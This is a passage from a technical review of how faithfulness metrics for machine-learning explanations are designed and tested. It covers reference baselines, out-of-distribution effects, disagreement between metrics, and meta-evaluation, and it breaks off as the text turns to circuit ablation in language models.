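A reference case makes the contrast explicit. For example, a lender might compare a refused applicant with an approved one. Researchers have also proposed a neutral baseline, an input on the boundary where the model's decision changes. Researchers have much the same options when they switch off internal parts of a language model.

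### Features that carry each other's information

Independent and conditional draws can lead to different conclusions about whether a feature matters at all. In the earlier lender example, the data lists both monthly and yearly income, but the model uses only the yearly figure. One applicant's yearly income puts the score 8 points above the average.

| Method and replacement | Yearly income (used) | Monthly income (unused) |
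|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, independent draws | 8 | 0 |
| Occlusion, conditional draws | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, independent draws | 8 | 0 |
| Shapley values, conditional draws | 4 | 4 |

With independent draws, the software replaces the applicant's yearly income with other people's, and the score returns to the average. With conditional draws, it may use only yearly incomes that match the applicant's monthly income. Only the original does, so the score doesn't change. Shapley values with conditional draws split the eight points equally because either income can be calculated from the other, so monthly income gets four points even though the model never uses it.

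Covert and colleagues argue for conditional draws, saying that no other approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Under certain conditions, attributions then measure how much information each feature carries about the output. That is a sensible aim for studying the data, but a nonzero attribution for the monthly figure is misleading to somebody who wants to know which inputs the model responds to.

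Independent draws also have a drawback, which is that they produce impossible applicants, such as people who earn 2,000 a month and 90,000 a year. This does no harm when the model ignores the monthly figure, but a model that combined the two would be scoring applicants unlike any it had learned from in training.

Software does not always show which kind of draw it uses. Covert and colleagues list SHAP under both kinds, and KernelSHAP, a common version of it, under independent draws. The "SHAP values" in two reports may therefore measure different things.

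### When the replacement becomes evidence

Impossible applicants are one example of out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from anything in the training data. Masked images are another. Sridhar and colleagues show a vision transformer that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out patches unrelated to the tumour, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still fully visible. A metric would record a large fall in the score and attribute it to the irrelevant patches.

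Researchers call a systematic distortion of this kind missingness bias. To measure it, they compare how often the model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with randomly chosen features removed:

$$\mathrm{Bias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}'}[\mathrm{Class}(f(x'))] \,\Big\|\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\mathrm{Class}(f(x))]\Bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of intact inputs, $\mathcal{D}'$ the distribution of altered ones, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of class frequencies are equal. If a model predicts "tumour" for 50% of intact scans but only 10% of masked ones, the bias is $0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.37$. Errors can cancel out, however. If masking turned equal numbers of "tumour" predictions into "healthy" and "healthy" predictions into "tumour", the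 bias would be zero.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute. They leave the model unchanged and fit a linear transformation of its raw outputs, so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the intact one. This often reduced the bias more than retraining or redesigning the model did, and LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected brain-scan model scored better on sufficiency. However, these explanations describe the corrected model, which differs from the original on exactly the altered inputs that the explanations depend on. A lender or hospital that deploys the original would therefore get a faithful account of a slightly different model. Deploying the corrected model would avoid this problem, and it was at least as accurate in the experiments.

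Unfamiliar inputs are a problem for metrics because they give the score a second reason to fall, besides the loss of information. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this criticism of pixel flipping (removing pixels in order of importance), which leaves isolated pixels on a blank background that are unlike anything in the training set. To explore how the two effects interact, the study compared removing pixels in the order an explanation gives with removing them at random.

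### How far rankings move in practice

In early work on tabular data, Haug and colleagues tested six kinds of baseline in four attribution methods, on five datasets including credit-card fraud and reoffending. For each combination, they masked the highest-ranked features with random noise and recorded how far the classifier's performance fell. No baseline was best in every case. Constants, blurring, averages over training examples and noise centred on the actual value often did well. Values drawn uniformly from a feature's whole range and the training example furthest from the input often did little better than a random control, if at all.

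Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the closer they are to the data distribution. Their test gives this only limited support, because they judged the other baselines against a single reference baseline, random noise. They also standardised the continuous features, so a constant baseline of zero would have equalled the average for those features.

Two years later, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, varied the baseline inside the metrics instead. They scored nine attribution methods and three dummy ones on 2,000 photographs, replacing pixels with black, white or one of two kinds of random value. Then they checked how well the rankings from different baselines agreed, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For pixel flipping, $\tau$ was sometimes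 below 0.2, so two baselines agreed on fewer than 60% of the pairs of methods. Of the six faithfulness metrics, only Selectivity stayed above 0.85 throughout, perhaps partly because it removes square patches instead of single pixels. Stassin and colleagues recommend trying several baselines when using these metrics.

The most thorough test of this kind is by Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*. They examined deletion and insertion on a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and on a vision transformer, with more than 20,000 explanations in all. An initial experiment computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs. They used eleven baselines on the ResNet50, which fall into four groups:

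| Group | Replacement for the removed pixels |
|---|---|
| Noise | Uniform noise; normally distributed noise |
| One colour | Black; a random colour; the mean or median colour of the dataset |
| Taken from the same image | Its average colour; its pixels shuffled across the whole image; its pixels shuffled locally |
| Spectral | The image with its frequency strengths scrambled; the image with its frequency phases scrambled |

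Under deletion, the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline, so someone promoting a particular method could have picked a baseline that favoured it. Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet50, but this seems a weak reason to prefer insertion because the result did not hold across models. On the vision transformer, tested with nine baselines, insertion rankings depended much more on the baseline, and deletion was as unreliable as on the ResNet50.

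Picard and colleagues argue that the stability of insertion is misleading. Insertion starts from an image that contains only the baseline. They measured how unusual each intermediate image was by the distance from its representation inside the network to that of the nearest training example. Most of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary ones. An attribution method can therefore score well on insertion by quickly making the image resemble the training data, whichever baseline it started from. The ranking of methods would then be consistent across baselines without necessarily measuring faithfulness.

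They estimate that about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images. But they also used 80% as the cut-off for marking the steps that supplied the bulk of each score, so it is safer to read the figure as "most" than as a precise measurement.

### The best explanation of a linear model

Picard and colleagues also prove that the problem does not depend on the complexity of deep networks. For a linear model, zeroing feature $i$ lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, so any method that ranks features by this product gets the lowest, and therefore best, deletion score. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, RISE and gradient times input all rank features this way.

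Picard and colleagues then consider a baseline that adds random noise to a removed feature instead of replacing it. The noise lies between 0 and 1 and averages one half, so the expected score changes by $w_i/2$, which does not depend on the feature's actual value $x_i$. They conclude that the best methods under this baseline are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, because both rank features by weight alone.

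Picard and colleagues' result has the wrong sign. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the model's score, and a lower curve is better under deletion, so starting with the largest weight gives the worst deletion score. In the linear example above, adding noise raises the expected score from 9 to 9.5 for feature 1 and to 10.5 for feature 2, so the better deletion order starts with feature 1, which has the smaller weight. The order they state is correct if the experimenter subtracts the noise, which lowers the expected score to 8.5 for feature 1 and 7.5 for feature 2.

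Their wider point still holds after the correction, because the best order depends on $w_i x_i$ with zeros but only on $w_i$ with added or subtracted noise, so one explanation cannot be best for both in general. The proof applies less directly to their experiments, where noise replaced the pixels. Replacing a feature with uniform noise lowers the expected score by $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$. In the example, the drops are 5.5 and 1.5, which give the same order as zeros. Added noise that averages zero would be no use here, because it leaves the expected score of a linear model unchanged and every order ties.

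### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove the information in the replaced region and leave an image that is not too unlike the training data. They measured removal by how far the model's raw outputs fell as the baseline replaced more of the image, and difference from the training data by the distance to the nearest training example.

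None of the existing baselines did well at both removing information and avoiding strange images, and those that removed more information produced stranger images. Many were also not neutral. When Picard and colleagues gave the ResNet50 images made up entirely of a baseline, it assigned a high probability to some class in most cases. A plain or noisy rectangle that looks empty to a person can therefore still push a classifier toward a class.

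A diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, can fill a removed region with a realistic replacement, so the altered image looks natural. Picard and colleagues argue that this can make a faithful explanation appear to fail. They adapt a well-known example from the paper that introduced LIME, in which a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation ranks the snow highest, so the deletion metric removes it first. The generator then uses the rest of the image to fill the gap with more snow, and the score hardly changes. If the metric removes the dog instead, the generator may fill that gap with snow too, adding to the evidence for a husky. Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks, one scattered at random and one structured, for which the generator restored nearly the same picture, so both explanations would get similar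 deletion scores.

The infill restores the snow, just as conditional draws restore the yearly income, because both can be predicted from the rest of the input. The objection is strong when the aim is to find out what the classifier uses, but weaker when the aim is to learn what a region adds to the rest of the image, since predictable snow adds little.

Picard and colleagues conclude that a baseline should not depend on the image but should depend on the model. Their own proposal uses optimisation to create an image for which the network's last hidden layer is as close to zero as possible. The final layer then has almost nothing to work with, and its output comes only from its built-in constants. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the average for the dataset and let the optimiser change only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall:

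$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\bigl\| f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\|_2^2,$$

where $r$ holds the fixed strengths, $\varphi$ the phases, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its last hidden layer. The procedure gave visibly different images for nine different models, so what counts as "no information" for one model may not do so for another.

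The resulting baseline achieved a better trade-off than the fixed ones, but it has several limits. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image. Every model needs its own baseline, which makes comparisons between models harder. A piece of a neutral image may not be neutral once the software pastes it into a photograph. The baseline's success also follows partly from its design, because an image that produces almost no internal activity will score well on a measure of how little activity reaches the output. Picard and colleagues do not show that rankings based on this baseline are closer to the truth.

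### Combining deletion and insertion

Another response is to accept that baselines differ and look for a score that depends less on the choice. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) built 40 test set-ups by combining five replacements, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet50. The replacements were the dataset's mean colour, colours from the image itself, pieces of other training images, a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels, and infill from a diffusion model. They ranked six attribution methods and a random control on 100 photographs.

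Removing the most important patches first, as in deletion, gave 17 different rankings across the 40 set-ups. Removing the least important first, which produces the same images as insertion in reverse order, gave 23.

To explain the differences, Blücher and colleagues examined the random control, where they replaced patches in random order and calculated $R$, the average probability of the original class over the whole process. $R$ depended most on the choice of replacement, followed by the number of patches, the model and the shape of the patches. Diffusion infill gave the highest values and pieces of other photographs the lowest, even though those pieces were natural images. The two networks had the same architecture but different training, and only one still recognised images with many grey patches. So you can't tell from how a baseline looks whether it will confuse a particular model.

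Blücher and colleagues treat a high $R$ as a sign that the altered images are reliable, because the model can still use what remains of the original. Picard and colleagues look at nearly the same thing, the model's output as more of the image is replaced, but treat a high value as a sign that the baseline has failed to remove information. We cannot tell from $R$ alone which interpretation is right. In the husky example, diffusion infill would keep the score high by restoring the snow, but the score would also stay high if the model coped well with gaps.

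The value of $R$ also limits how much any explanation can achieve. With the areas under the two curves written as $\mathrm{MIF}$ (most important first) and $\mathrm{LIF}$ (least important first), a good explanation makes $\mathrm{MIF}$ small and $\mathrm{LIF}$ large. If $R$ is 0.1, the explanation can beat the random control by at most 0.1 on the first measure but by up to 0.9 on the second. Blücher and colleagues add the two gains together and call the result the symmetric relevance gain:

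$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - \mathrm{MIF}) + (\mathrm{LIF} - R) = \mathrm{LIF} - \mathrm{MIF}.$$

The random control cancels out. With this score, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 different rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the order. The scores also varied less across set-ups. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate gains.

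They also tested whether an explanation scores better when it uses the same baseline as the metric, as the explanations in *DocXEval* did. Shapley values scored 0.47 when both used the pixel-extending algorithm, and 0.40 when the explanation used the least suitable baseline they tried. Sharing a baseline therefore helped, but even without it Shapley values scored higher than layer-wise relevance propagation, which scored 0.35.

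Picard and colleagues computed the combined score for twelve attribution methods and ten baselines on their ResNet50, and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had left out the baselines that remove the most information. That may be right, but the two tests also differ in how many entries they rank. Seven entries can appear in 5,040 orders and twelve in about 479 million, so small changes in score are much more likely to change the ranking in the larger test. The safest reading is that the combined score helped across the set-ups Blücher and colleagues chose, but that the benefit does not extend to every baseline in use.

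The linear example suggests a deeper reason. Here are the combined scores for its two possible orders, averaging each curve over its three points:

| Reference baseline | Feature 1 ranked first | Feature 2 ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| (5, −1) | −1.67 | 1.67 |

With zeros, ranking feature 1 first gives a deletion curve of 9, 3, 0 and an insertion curve of 0, 6, 9, so the insertion average is higher by 1. With the other baseline, the same ranking gives 9, 8, 2 and 2, 3, 9, and the insertion average is lower. The better-scoring ranking therefore changes with the baseline, as it did for deletion alone. Subtracting one curve from the other corrects for baselines that lower every curve faster or slower, but not for comparing the input with a different alternative, which is the only way the two baselines differ in this model.

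## How often metrics disagree, and what testing them can settle

Small worked examples prove that faithfulness metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, but they don't show how often this happens on trained models. *DocXEval*, the 2026 benchmark of document models, measured strong agreement among several metrics, while three studies from 2019 to 2023 found little agreement.

### Strong agreement among some metrics

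Saifullah and colleagues compared how their faithfulness metrics ranked the 13 explanation methods across all eight datasets and four models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and near 0 for unrelated ones.

| Faithfulness metric | Correlation with the others |
|---|---|
| Area over the perturbation curve, area between the perturbation curves, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate | Strong within this group |
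| Sensitivity-n | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimate |
| Infidelity | None |
| Monotonicity | None |

The area between the perturbation curves measures the gap between the results of removing the least important features first and removing the most important features first. Faithfulness estimate correlates each feature's attribution with the effect of removing that feature. Sensitivity-n compares the summed attributions of a group of features with the effect of removing the group.

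The strong correlations are reassuring, because sufficiency and removal metrics can in principle rank different explanations first. Group size also mattered little here. Removing 20%, 40% or 60% of the features gave very similar rankings, whereas in the model with two credit bureaus, changing the group size completely reversed the ranking.

Part of the agreement may come from the design of the comparison. The metrics in the strongly correlated group all replaced the same words and image patches with the same values, while Infidelity added noise directly to the inputs. The comparison also included several simple gradient methods that did badly on most metrics, and agreement about the worst methods raises a rank correlation a great deal. If two metrics put the same seven methods at the bottom in the same order but ranked the top six in opposite orders, their correlation would still be 0.81,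 even though they would disagree completely about which method to use.

Methods that score well can also disagree about which features a model relies on. Raw attention weights and Integrated Gradients were both among the three most consistent methods. When a model sorted scanned pages by type, up to 80% of the features that attention ranked highest were parts of the image, while Integrated Gradients mostly highlighted the text. A developer who wanted to know whether the model relies on the text or the layout would get opposite answers from these two methods.

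### Earlier studies found much less

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained one network to sort small photographs into ten classes and scored four attribution methods on 10,000 test images. They also scored an edge map of each photograph, which doesn't depend on the model.

When the most important pixels were removed first, either gradient times input or SHAP ranked highest, depending on the colour that replaced them. When the least important pixels were removed first, the order reversed, with the edge map among the best and gradient times input last.

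Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, edge-like maps give low importance to large areas of a single colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Second, gradient times input and SHAP give negative values to pixels that count against the predicted class. The test removes these pixels early, which should raise the class probability, but the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%, both methods did better than random removal.

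Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, combined three attribution methods with four reference baselines, added random explanations, and ranked the results with three metrics on five tabular datasets. The first metric was the prediction gap on important features. The second, ablation, disturbs features in order of importance and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the right answers. The third, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the shapes of the others.

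The rankings showed little consensus. Disagreement is unsurprising for bottleneck distance, which gives better scores to explanations that resemble the other candidates. As Barr and colleagues point out, it would probably select a poor explanation if most of the candidates were poor. But even by the prediction gap alone, the best baseline on a dataset of spam emails changed with the number of features disturbed. It was a set of examples from the opposite class for up to 11 features, a sample of the training data for 12 to 41, and the median for more than 41.

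Stassin and colleagues compared metrics with one another and found that no pair of faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on every model and dataset. Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate came close, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.82 and 0.73 on two networks trained on the same large photograph collection. By comparison, two metrics of how concise an explanation is had a $\tau$ of at least 0.94 throughout.

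These results don't directly contradict *DocXEval*, because the studies measured different kinds of agreement. *DocXEval* tested whether two metrics rank methods alike. Tomsett and colleagues also tested, for one method at a time, whether two metrics give high scores to the same images. The correlation between scores from faithfulness estimate and the area over the perturbation curve was between 0.00 and 0.34. Two metrics could agree about which method is best on average but disagree about which of that method's explanations are good.

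### Three causes of disagreement

Low agreement between metrics can mean that one of them doesn't work in the setting, that the sample is too small, or that the metrics test different claims. An experimenter can tell these apart by testing each metric separately before comparing it with others.

| Cause | Check | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| A metric doesn't work in this setting | Score random and deliberately damaged explanations as well | They score about as well as real ones, however many inputs the experimenter adds |
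| Sampling noise | Repeat the metric on new inputs or with new random draws | The ranking changes between runs, and settles as the sample grows |
| The metrics test different claims | Run both checks on each metric | Each metric detects damage and repeats its own ranking, but the rankings still differ |

Monotonicity didn't work as a metric in *DocXEval* because its scores were nearly all zero and so couldn't correlate with anything. Three years earlier, Stassin and colleagues found that their version almost always returned "false", so they replaced it with the proportion of steps on which the model's output moved in the right direction. The all-or-nothing scoring was at fault, and the idea behind the metric may still be sound.

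Infidelity is harder to judge. It gave nearly identical scores to all methods except the two based on attention, but it was also the metric that used noise instead of replacement values. Rerunning it with the other metrics' replacement values would show whether the formula or the noise caused the similar scores. The result is a good reason to distrust this version of infidelity on these document models, but not to reject the metric in general.

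Noise can come from too few methods as well as too few inputs. Stassin and colleagues had thousands of images but only twelve methods to rank. Their six metrics form fifteen pairs to test, and correcting for multiple tests raises the threshold for significance. By a rough calculation, the strongest of the fifteen correlations needs a $\tau$ of about 0.65 to be significant. Two metrics that ordered three-quarters of the pairs of methods the same way would have a $\tau$ of 0.5, which usually would not be significant. Finding no significant correlation is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds.

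Psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, has a standard formula for the effect of noise on a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_A\, r_B},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the correlations of each metric with a repeat of itself, and the errors are independent. If both metrics repeat themselves with a correlation of 0.6, they can't be expected to correlate above 0.6 with each other, even if they measure exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.2 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.33, which noise alone can't explain.

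Tomsett and colleagues borrowed another tool from the same field, Krippendorff's $\alpha$. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods, and measured the agreement between judges as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The highest value was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. That value fell to 0.37 without the edge map, whose rank was unusually consistent.

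The average ranking can be reliable even when $\alpha$ is low. If one method beats another on 55% of images, a single image is weak evidence of which is better, but over 10,000 images the standard error of that percentage is half a percentage point. The variation matters more to someone relying on a single explanation, such as a refused applicant, because the best method on average may not be the best for that case. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences between images. Photographs of frogs, for instance, gave better scores than other classes when the most important pixels were removed first, and worse scores when the least important were.

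A metric can also easily be consistent without measuring anything. For example, one that ranked methods alphabetically would have an $\alpha$ of 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reused two of these tests, accordingly treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a valid metric.

Some faults affect certain methods more than others, so nearly equal scores wouldn't reveal them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes one such fault in metrics for language models. Some metrics remove more or less of each word's information depending on its attribution, so they can remove different amounts of text for methods that spread their scores differently. The paper corrects for the expected loss, which makes the comparison fairer. It still distinguishes explanations that pick out a compact,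 sufficient set of evidence from those that cover the evidence broadly, and these are two different claims to test.

### Comparing explanations with random ones

Researchers call the testing of metrics meta-evaluation. An obvious way to do it is to collect pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful, and count how often a metric ranks that one higher. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call this rate diagnosticity:

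$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ ranks $u$ above $v$. A perfect metric would have a diagnosticity of 1, and one that ranked the pair at random would have 0.5.

Nobody can be sure which of two explanations is more faithful while the metrics are in dispute. Chan and colleagues therefore used pairs in which it seemed safe to assume that one explanation was more faithful than the other. They picked a text and an explanation method at random, generated the method's explanation, and paired it with a less faithful one that gave every word a random score. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text collections and two models, the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network.

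| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, convolutional network (%) | Average model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity, as a correlation | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with output | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of words whose removal changes the decision | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

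Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest scores and needed few model runs. Monotonicity also did well, because they computed it as a correlation instead of a yes-or-no answer. A benchmark result for "monotonicity" may therefore not apply to another metric with the same name.

The 8% in the last row is low mainly because ties count as failures. Removing one word rarely changes a decision, so both explanations usually got the same score. The metric is therefore of little use for comparing individual explanations, but the 8% doesn't mean that it usually scored the random explanation higher.

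Random explanations are easy to rank below real ones. Chan and colleagues prove that their estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$, the chance that the random explanation is the more faithful one, but the proof assumes that a metric is as accurate on these pairs as on harder ones. A metric that always ranked real explanations above random ones, but ranked two real ones at random, would score 100% on this test and be useless for choosing a method.

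Diagnosticity also depends on which methods supply the "more faithful" explanations. In the loan case from the start, Integrated Gradients ranks missed payments first and Shapley values rank recent credit applications first. Suppose each explanation names only its top feature, and a random explanation names one of the four features with equal probability:

| Source of the "more faithful" explanation | Comprehensiveness ranks it above the random one | Sufficiency ranks it above the random one |
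|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 50% of the time | Never |
| Shapley values | 25% of the time | 75% of the time |

Missed payments score well when removed but badly when kept alone, while recent applications score best when kept alone. A researcher would choose comprehensiveness after testing the metrics with Integrated Gradients, but sufficiency after testing them with Shapley values. Chan and colleagues used LIME, word removal and four gradient variants, so small gaps such as 76.7% versus 73.6% may partly reflect that choice of methods.

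The two metrics disagree on some pairs of real explanations. For one film review, LIME's explanation ranked first of four by the share of words needed to change the decision and last by sufficiency, while word removal's explanation had the opposite ranks. Comparing explanations with a random one can't settle which of two real explanations is better.

Random controls are more useful for ruling metrics out. Sarpong and Commey describe a metric that checks attributions for completeness. Methods such as Integrated Gradients pass it automatically, but random numbers rescaled to the right total would pass too, so passing doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

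On images, Stassin and colleagues found that no faithfulness metric consistently gave poor ranks to their three dummy maps (random values, detected edges and a blob in the middle). Pixel flipping and Selectivity ranked the random map well on one of the networks. Monotonicity ranked the blob first or last, depending on the dataset. The blob may sometimes deserve a decent score, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, but there is no similar reason for random values to score well.

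### Small and large disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, avoid the need to know which explanation is better. They argue that without correct explanations to compare against, nobody can test whether a metric measures what it should, but anyone can test whether it behaves consistently. Their tool, MetaQuantus, checks for two kinds of failure:

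1. The experimenter makes a small change to the input or to the model's weights, small enough to leave the predicted class unchanged. The metric's results should stay nearly the same.
2. The experimenter makes a disruptive change, for example by randomising the input or the weights. The metric's results should now change clearly.

With this design, the experimenter can see from the model's output how strong each disturbance was, which is a practical advantage over tests that disturb the explanation directly. The design can help researchers choose a metric's settings as well as compare metrics.

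The test assumes that the explanation stays the same when the prediction does. This is often reasonable, but it fails near a point where the model switches from one feature to another. In the loan formula, the term $6\min(x_1, x_2)$ depends only on the smaller count. If the two counts are nearly equal, a tiny change can switch which one the term depends on, even though the lender still refuses the loan. A good metric might then rightly give a different result, which the test would record as instability.

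Passing these tests doesn't guarantee much on its own, either. A metric that ignored the explanation and returned the model's confidence would pass, because its score would change little under small disturbances and a lot when the weights were scrambled. Scoring random explanations as a control would reveal the flaw, since they would get the same scores as real ones. The two kinds of test therefore work better together.

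Hedström and colleagues give an example that neither test would resolve. They trained a network to recognise digits pasted onto photographs and compared three explanation methods. The plain gradient ranked first or last depending on which faithfulness metric they used. If both metrics were stable and responsive, a researcher would know that the disagreement was probably not an accident, but would still not know which ranking to use.

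### Models with a known answer

A more ambitious approach is to build a test where the right explanation is known in advance. Barr and colleagues used logistic regression on synthetic data, where each feature adds its value times its weight to the score that the model converts to a probability. They damaged the correct explanations by shuffling a growing share of them between cases, from none to all.

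A good metric's score should get steadily worse as more explanations are put in the wrong place, but only ablation's did. Bottleneck distance was not consistent until about half the explanations were in the wrong place, and the prediction gap moved up and down. This test is more demanding than a comparison with random explanations because it checks degrees of damage, but the result covers only one simple model and one choice of settings. Ablation also measures how well the model predicts the right answers, so passing this test doesn't show that ablation can test every claim about what the model uses.

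The "correct" explanations depend on a choice of baseline. Multiplying a feature's value by its weight gives its contribution relative to a baseline of zero, and as the earlier linear model showed, another baseline can reverse the order of the contributions without being wrong. Barr and colleagues nevertheless expected the value-times-weight explanations to rank above all the others, including those computed from medians or from other cases. An explanation that is correct for a different baseline could therefore be ranked as worse.

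Designing a dataset so that certain features determine the correct class doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained on it will use those features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the correct class. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data while ignoring the objects in the centre. A benchmark that counted those objects as important would have penalised a faithful explanation for leaving them out.

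Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Their main model identifies which patch colour covers the most pixels in an image. One part of the network detects each colour, another counts its pixels, and the counts become the class scores. Every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, supporting the prediction if it is the predicted colour and opposing it otherwise. Background pixels have no effect.

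They scored each attribution from 0 to 1, combining how much of it fell on relevant pixels with how many of those pixels it covered. Methods needed at least 0.5 to pass. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed only when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey with red, green and blue values of 20. Both failed with a black baseline, even though a person could hardly see the difference between the two colours.

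Other methods' results also depended on their settings. LIME first groups pixels into segments, and it passed with some segmentation methods but not others. With one of them, it passed at a threshold of 0.5 but failed at 0.6, so the result also depends on the chosen threshold. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but was often wrong about whether they counted for or against the prediction.

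The same set-up can test the metrics. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by their agreement with the known answer, then checked how closely three metrics reproduced that ranking. They used two versions of the network. Colours outside the planned set had no effect in the first version, but in the second they activated extra channels with random connections, to imitate a trained network's erratic response to out-of-distribution inputs.

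| Metric | Spearman correlation with the known ranking: unfamiliar colours have no effect | Unfamiliar colours disturb the network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs made all three metrics less accurate, and insertion's ranking became almost unrelated to the known one. This supports the argument by Picard and colleagues that insertion rankings can be stable without being faithful. But insertion did poorly even when unfamiliar colours were harmless, so those colours can't be the only problem. It may also do poorly because the class probability responds so steeply to the pixel counts. With two colours, a lead of five pixels already gives the winning colour a probability above 99%, so restoring more pixels barely changes it.

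It is uncertain how far these numbers carry over to trained models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones, and they did not test transformers. Trained networks may also respond to unfamiliar inputs systematically instead of at random. Masking, for example, pushed the brain-scan model towards "healthy". The results are better evidence that a metric can fail for a particular reason than of how often it fails in practice.

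The paper draws conclusions about explanation methods only from failures. A failure shows that a method isn't faithful for every model of the kind it is claimed to cover, but a pass doesn't show that it is. Even a failure applies only to the settings tested, as the two baselines for Integrated Gradients show. The background colour is the right baseline because the designers built the network to ignore it, but a real lender's model has no input value set aside to mean "nothing".

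### When two sound metrics disagree

The hand-built network also leaves out the cases where the metrics disagree most. It counts colours by adding up pixels, so no pixel can substitute for another. The lender's model with two credit bureaus is just as well understood, but its two bankruptcy reports are perfect substitutes. So when an explanation may name two features, comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank different pairs highest, and each gives its worst score to the pair the other ranks highest.

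Of the three causes, only a difference in claims can explain this. The calculation is exact, the inputs include no random sample, and both metrics respond correctly to the changes they test. To use this model as a test with a known answer, a designer would first have to decide which pair is correct. That decision would determine the test's result, because choosing both reports would favour comprehensiveness, and choosing one report and the change of address would favour sufficiency.

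Shanklin and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that checking how reliably a metric measures something doesn't show that it is the right thing to measure. Meta-evaluation can eliminate a metric that gives every explanation a 0, or one that can't distinguish real explanations from noise, but it can't determine whether the lender should tell an applicant which records the refusal depended on or which were enough to produce the score.

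## The same choices for language models: circuits and written explanations

An attribution shows which inputs mattered to an output, but not how the model used them. Researchers who study language models therefore also look for the internal components that produced the output, or ask the model to write an explanation. Both kinds of explanation need faithfulness metrics, which involve many of the same design choices as metrics for feature attributions.

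### Switching off the rest of the model

A circuit is a subset of a model's internal components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. In a language model, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word.

The best-studied example uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2, an early language model. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. Here they measure the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and the circuit's score is the percentage of the full model's difference that it retains. This is the same idea as sufficiency, applied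 to internal components instead of words.

As with input features, switching off a component means replacing its values, which are called activations. Researchers call this ablation, and each type of ablation is a reference baseline for the inside of the model:

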